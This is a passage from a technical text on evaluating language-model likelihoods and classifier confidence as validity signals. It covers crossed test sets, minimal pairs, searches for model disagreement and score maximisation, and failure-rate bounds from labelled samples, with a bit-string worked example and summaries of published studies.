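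The tester then tabulates the average log-likelihood, the average confidence and the share of correct labels for each combination. There is a mismatch if a score changes when only the background changes, or stays the same when the class or the validity changes. For the bit strings, the table looks like this:

| Ones among the class bits | Ones among the background bits | ln p(x), right check bit | ln p(x), wrong check bit | Confidence, either check bit |
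|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 810 (usual) | −361.3 | −361.3 | 0.9997 |
| 60 | 450 (coin flips) | −1,152.3 | −1,152.3 | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 810 (usual) | −364.6 | −364.6 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 450 (coin flips) | −1,155.6 | −1,155.6 | 0.5 |

The log-likelihood differs far more between backgrounds than between classes, so the background effect is obvious. The invalid strings in the set make the broken check bit obvious too, and a test that crossed class and background using only valid strings would have missed it.

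A test input can keep a misleading cue and leave out the class feature. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for a classifier that sorts celebrity photographs into blond and not blond. Hair colour correlates with gender in this task, so the test uses pictures of bald men, who have the gender cue but no hair to classify. A similar test for a film review classifier could use cinema listings written in slang. A listing contains no opinion, so a confident "positive" would show that the classifier relies on style.

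Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no background features and two classes would take about 41,000 strings, at 20 for each of the 2,048 combinations, so a tester has to choose a few features. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find candidates in a classifier's training data. The method expresses each possible feature as a yes-or-no rule, applies the rule to every text and counts how often the feature occurs with each label. If 200 of 1,000 positive reviews contain an exclamation mark and 50 of 1,000 negative ones do, the odds of finding one are 4.75 times as high in positive reviews. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong. A feature has to pass this test on one part of the data and again on another.

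These statistics can't distinguish a misleading cue from a real class feature. The word "beautifully" would probably pass too, so a person still has to decide which features belong to the class. The procedure also detects only features that correlate with a label. Likelihood can depend on features uncorrelated with the label, as it does on the background bits, so a tester should also check how strongly likelihood correlates with length, composition and style.

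### Minimal pairs with a pooled set

To make minimal pairs, a tester takes valid strings and changes each one slightly so that it breaks a rule. The labels come from the rule if a program makes the changes, and otherwise from speakers or an assay. The tester first computes how often the valid string in a pair has the higher score, then pools all the strings and computes the AUROC for separating valid from invalid ones, which requires no further labels.

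In the bit-string example, each pair consists of a string with the right check bit and the same string with the wrong one. The two always have equal scores, so the pairs reveal the broken check bit immediately. If the model had partly learned the rule and gave the right check bit a probability of 0.9, the valid string would score ln 9, or 2.2 nats, higher in every pair. But the background makes the log-likelihood vary by about 20 nats between strings, so the pooled AUROC would be only 0.53.

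We can work out how far apart the two results should be. Let d be the average number of nats that an error costs, s the standard deviation of this cost across pairs, and σ the standard deviation of the valid strings' log-likelihoods. If all of these follow independent bell curves, then

share of pairs ranked correctly = Φ(d / s)

pooled AUROC = Φ(d / √(2σ² + s²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 6.9, s = 8.2 and σ = 10, likelihood ranks 80% of the pairs correctly but has a pooled AUROC of 0.66. This resembles the results of Hu and colleagues for grammar, about 80% on pairs and at most 0.75 on pooled sentences. Even if every error cost exactly 6.9 nats, σ would have to be below 3 nats for the pooled AUROC to reach 0.95.

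If a score passes both tests, a developer can set a threshold on it, at least for strings like those in the test. If it passes on pairs but fails on the pooled set, the score responds to the rule, but other differences between strings affect it more. A developer can still use it to choose between close variants, such as two edits of the same sentence, but not to accept or reject a single string.

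A score that passes on the pooled set but fails on pairs may be relying on a shortcut. Suppose the valid sentences come from newspapers and most of the invalid ones from language learners' essays. A score could separate the two groups by topic alone. To check for this, the tester can train a simple classifier on word counts. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* used such a classifier to measure how separable its text collections were, and the AUROC was at least 0.967 for all 12 background shifts. If word counts separate the valid strings from the invalid ones this well, a good pooled result is weak evidence that the score detects violations of the rule.

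When a score fails both tests, either the model hasn't learned the rule or the pairs are badly matched. In one published collection, Hu and colleagues found "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" paired with a sentence about falling apples. To exclude such cases, they dropped the quarter of the pairs with the largest edit distances. They also used a separate language model to estimate how similar the two sentences in each pair were in meaning, and sorted the pairs into ten groups by similarity. If the share of correctly ranked pairs is high in the most similar group and falls as the meanings diverge, poor matching probably explains many of the errors.

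### Searching for disagreement

Crossed sets and minimal pairs test only the features and rules that somebody thought of. Another approach is to search for strings on which two models disagree, then use human judgments to decide which model is right. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023) did this with nine language models in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*. Two predicted each word from the one or two words before it, two were recurrent networks, and five were transformers, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

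All the sentences were eight words long. On each trial, people saw two sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing. The 100 participants were native English speakers in ten groups, and each group saw different sentences. The nine models form 36 pairs, and each participant judged four sentence pairs for each pair of models. They also judged nine random sentence pairs and 12 control pairs, in which one sentence was a scrambled copy of the other. The researchers replaced 21 people who failed more than one control.

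On the random pairs of natural sentences, no model predicted people's choices significantly better than another, because the models nearly always gave the same sentence the higher probability. The researchers then selected natural pairs in which one model gave an above-median probability to only the first sentence and another model gave one to only the second. On these pairs, many of the differences in how well the models predicted people's choices were significant. GPT-2 and RoBERTa matched people's choices most often, and the model that used only the previous word matched them least often.

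For a harder test, they altered sentences automatically. Starting from a natural sentence n, a program changed one word at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 29,157 words. It looked for a sentence s that made

ln p(s) under model 1 as low as possible, while ln p(s) ≥ ln p(n) under model 2

and stopped after eight attempts in a row had brought no improvement. Swapping the two models gave a second altered sentence.

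In one of the resulting pairs, GPT-2 gave a higher log-probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" (−40.5) than to "You can reach his stories on an instant" (−64.9). RoBERTa and all ten people who saw the pair ranked them the other way round. On pairs of altered sentences, the three weakest models' rankings matched people's judgments less than half the time.

People also compared altered sentences with the originals. GPT-2 gave "We either wish for it or ourselves do" a slightly higher probability than the original, "I always cover for him and make excuses", but all ten people chose the original. When the program lowered the weakest model's probability without lowering GPT-2's, people preferred the altered sentence in only 22 of 100 trials. All nine models did worse than chance on such comparisons.

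The models are old, and a newer one might reject many of these sentences, but the comparison between test methods is less likely to become outdated. The models looked equally good on random pairs, but not on a similar number of selected pairs. Golan and colleagues also collected the labels cheaply, paying each participant $5.95 for 165 choices, or less than four cents per choice. But several people have to judge each pair, because pairs that models disagree about are often hard for people too. At least nine of the ten people agreed on 52% of the random pairs, but on only 37% of the natural pairs that the models disagreed about.

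### Later uses

Two later papers apply the idea to newer systems. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared eight language models by choosing instructions to which two models gave very different answers. People then picked the better answer or declared a tie. A tie could mean that both answers were good or both were bad, so different answers don't always reveal an error. A plain search can also keep finding the same type of failure, so the researchers added a penalty for instructions that resembled those already chosen.

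*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models, which score answers to help train language models. For each pair of reward models, the researchers chose the ten cases where the two disagreed most about which of two answers was better and by how much, giving 450 cases in total. The reward models' agreement with the judge, a language model called Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%, and their ranking differed considerably from the one on a standard benchmark. Because the judge was a language model, the results don't measure agreement with people.

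These percentages also don't estimate how often a reward model is right in normal use. They average 49.9%, as expected if the two models took opposite sides in nearly every case, since the judge can then agree with only one of them. Even two excellent models that rarely disagree would average about 50% on the cases where they do.

### A likelihood against a classifier

The same search works for a likelihood and a classifier, but their scores first need a common scale. Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. This works badly for log-likelihoods, because a single string at −2,000 nats would squeeze ordinary strings between −300 and −60 nats into the top eighth of the scale. Converting each score to a percentile among held-out strings avoids this. The tester can then pick strings from a large unlabelled collection with a high percentile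 on one score and a low percentile on the other.

The tester can also alter strings one symbol at a time. Starting from a string n, one search makes

ln p(x) as low as possible, while confidence(x) ≥ confidence(n)

and the other makes

confidence(x) as low as possible, while ln p(x) ≥ ln p(n)

People who can't see the scores then say which label fits each string, if any, and whether the string is valid. The tester should mix in some unaltered strings to see how often people reject ordinary ones.

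When two language models rank a pair of sentences in opposite orders, at least one of them must disagree with people. Likelihood and confidence can disagree even when both are right, so the interpretation depends on the label:

| Likelihood | Confidence | People's verdict | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Clearly in one class | The classifier missed a class feature |
| High | Low | Between two classes | Neither score is at fault |
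| High | Low | Invalid | High likelihood doesn't indicate validity here |
| Low | High | Clearly in the predicted class | The wording or background is unusual, and neither score is at fault |
| Low | High | Invalid, or in none of the classes | High confidence doesn't indicate class membership here |

In the bit-string example, we can start from a string with 60 class ones and 810 background ones. The first search turns every background one into a zero, which lowers the log-likelihood by 1,780 nats and leaves the confidence unchanged. The second search turns ten class ones into zeros, which lowers the confidence to 0.5 and the log-likelihood by 3.4 nats. Turning two background zeros into ones then raises the log-likelihood by more than 3.4 nats. Both searches therefore reveal the background effect.

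The check bit affects neither score, so the searches don't change it. Flipping any other bit either breaks the rule or restores it, and about half of the strings from the first search end up invalid. A tester would notice this only by checking the rule as well as the class.

Golan and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which a strong language model keeps the search within one kind of text, such as film reviews, while two sentiment classifiers compete. They warn that this is harder than it seems, because their results show that language models often accept badly formed sentences.

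An overall correlation between two scores cannot replace such a search. In the category-naming task of Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B's generator and validator scores had a correlation of 0.764 over all answers, but only 0.451 among incorrect ones.

### Raising one score

A search for disagreement can miss strings that both scores wrongly favour, such as a review that consists of "great" twenty times. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods are needed to find failures common to all models. One is to raise a single score as far as possible. The tester starts from ordinary valid strings, tries small edits, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats this until no edit raises it further. People or a rule then label the final strings and some from earlier in the search as valid or invalid. There is a mismatch if the share of valid strings falls as the score rises.

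This search again starts from a valid string with 60 class ones and 810 background ones, and turns 90 background zeros and 40 class zeros into ones. The log-likelihood rises by 214 nats, 198 of them from the background. The string switches between valid and invalid at each of the 130 steps, so labeling the intermediate strings would also reveal the broken check bit.

Nearly every search that starts from a class A string ends at the same string of 1,000 ones, so a hundred searches would yield very few distinct strings to label. A penalty on similarity, like the one Feng, Ding and colleagues used for instructions, would also help here.

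The best real example is a follow-up experiment by Golan and colleagues, although it used a search for disagreement. BERT and similar models predict a hidden token from the words on both sides, so they don't directly provide a likelihood for a whole sentence. A popular substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which adds up the log-probability of each token given all the others. Golan and colleagues compared it with their own method, which starts with all the words hidden, reveals them in a random order and averages the log-likelihood over 100 orders.

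On random pairs of natural sentences, the pseudo-log-likelihood predicted people's choices at least as well as the new method. The researchers then searched for sentence pairs that the two methods ranked in opposite order. ELECTRA's pseudo-log-likelihood was −34.0 for "Brezhnev ingenuity disembarking Acapulco methamphetamine arthropods unaccompanied Khrushchev" and −62.8 for "And diplomacy is more people to the place". All 30 participants chose the second sentence.

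The high score comes from long words that the model splits into several tokens. If it splits "Acapulco" into three, any two of them make the third easy to guess, so each token has a high probability given the others and the whole word barely lowers the score. A proper likelihood would give the word a lower score because its first token is hard to predict without the others. Ordinary sentences contain few such words, so the fault had little effect on the random pairs.

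A search can prove that invalid strings with high scores exist, but it can't show how often the system will output them. That depends partly on how the system uses the score. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is invalid but scores higher than any valid one. A system that outputs a single random candidate fails 0.1% of the time. If it generates 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it fails 9.5% of the time, and with 1,000 candidates, 63%. Testers should therefore search at least as extensively as the deployed system will.

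### Labelled samples by likelihood band

To estimate how often a system fails, a tester has to label random samples. These should come from the inputs the system will receive in deployment or, if the system generates strings, from its own output.

Suppose that n independent samples contain no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

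(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 samples and no failures, the bound is 0.1%. A single failure raises it to about 0.16%. If people notice only 80% of failures, the bound with no reported failures is 3 / (0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%.

When a tester labels a random sample, most of the labels go to ordinary strings, where failures may be rare. Computing a likelihood takes little compute, so the tester can score a much larger collection, divide it into bands by log-likelihood per token and label some strings from each band. If the least likely 1% of strings have a failure rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 0.05%, the overall rate is about 0.25%. A random sample of 300 strings would then have a 47% chance of containing no failures, while a sample of 300 from the least likely 1% would contain about 60. To estimate the overall rate from the banded sample, the tester multiplies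 each band's failure rate by its share of the source and adds the results.

The tester can divide the strings by confidence in the same way. If the failure rate is no lower in the high-scoring bands than in the low-scoring ones, the score doesn't help identify failures on this source.

The bound for a single band is looser than the overall bound. If ten equally large bands have 300 labelled strings each and no string fails, the overall bound is still 0.1%, but the bound for any one band is 1%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be about 1.8%.

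The 3/n bound limits the total probability of failing strings under the source that produced the samples, but not their number or how often another source produces them. If a new source makes each failing string at most k times as probable as before, the failure rate is at most k times the old bound. In the earlier corpora of true and false sentences, the share of negated sentences rose from 10% to 90%. If nothing else changes, k is 9 and a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.9%. But when coin flips replace the background bits, a typical new string is about e⁴⁶⁰ times as probable as before, so the bound is useless.

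The samples also have to be independent and new. Three thousand answers to 30 questions are not 3,000 independent samples of what users will ask. If the developer fixes the failures in a sample and then retests the system on the same strings, finding no failures doesn't justify the bound.

For the bit strings, samples from the original source can't reveal the broken check bit because they are always valid. Half of the model's own output is invalid, so ten strings sampled from the model have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being valid. Neither kind of sample is likely ever to contain a coin-flip background. The last two columns of the table show the results of each test on this model.

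| Test | Detects | Misses | Cost of labels | Background effect? | Broken check bit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed test set | Scores that depend on the chosen background features | Features that nobody chose | Moderate, but it grows with every feature | Yes | Yes, if the set includes invalid strings |
| Minimal pairs with a pooled set | Whether a score responds to a rule, and whether other differences outweigh it | Rules that nobody thought to break | Low if a program makes the pairs, high if each needs an assay | Only if the model has partly learned the rule | Yes |
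| Disagreement search | Strings on which two scores diverge | Errors that both scores share | Few strings, but several people for each | Yes | Only if the tester checks the rule |
| Score-maximising search | Invalid strings with high scores | How often such strings occur in use | Few strings | Yes | Only if the tester checks the rule |
| Labelled samples by likelihood band | The failure rate on the sampled source | Very rare strings and other sources | High, about 3,000 labels for a bound of 0.1% | No, because coin-flip backgrounds almost never occur | Yes in the model's output, no in strings from the source |
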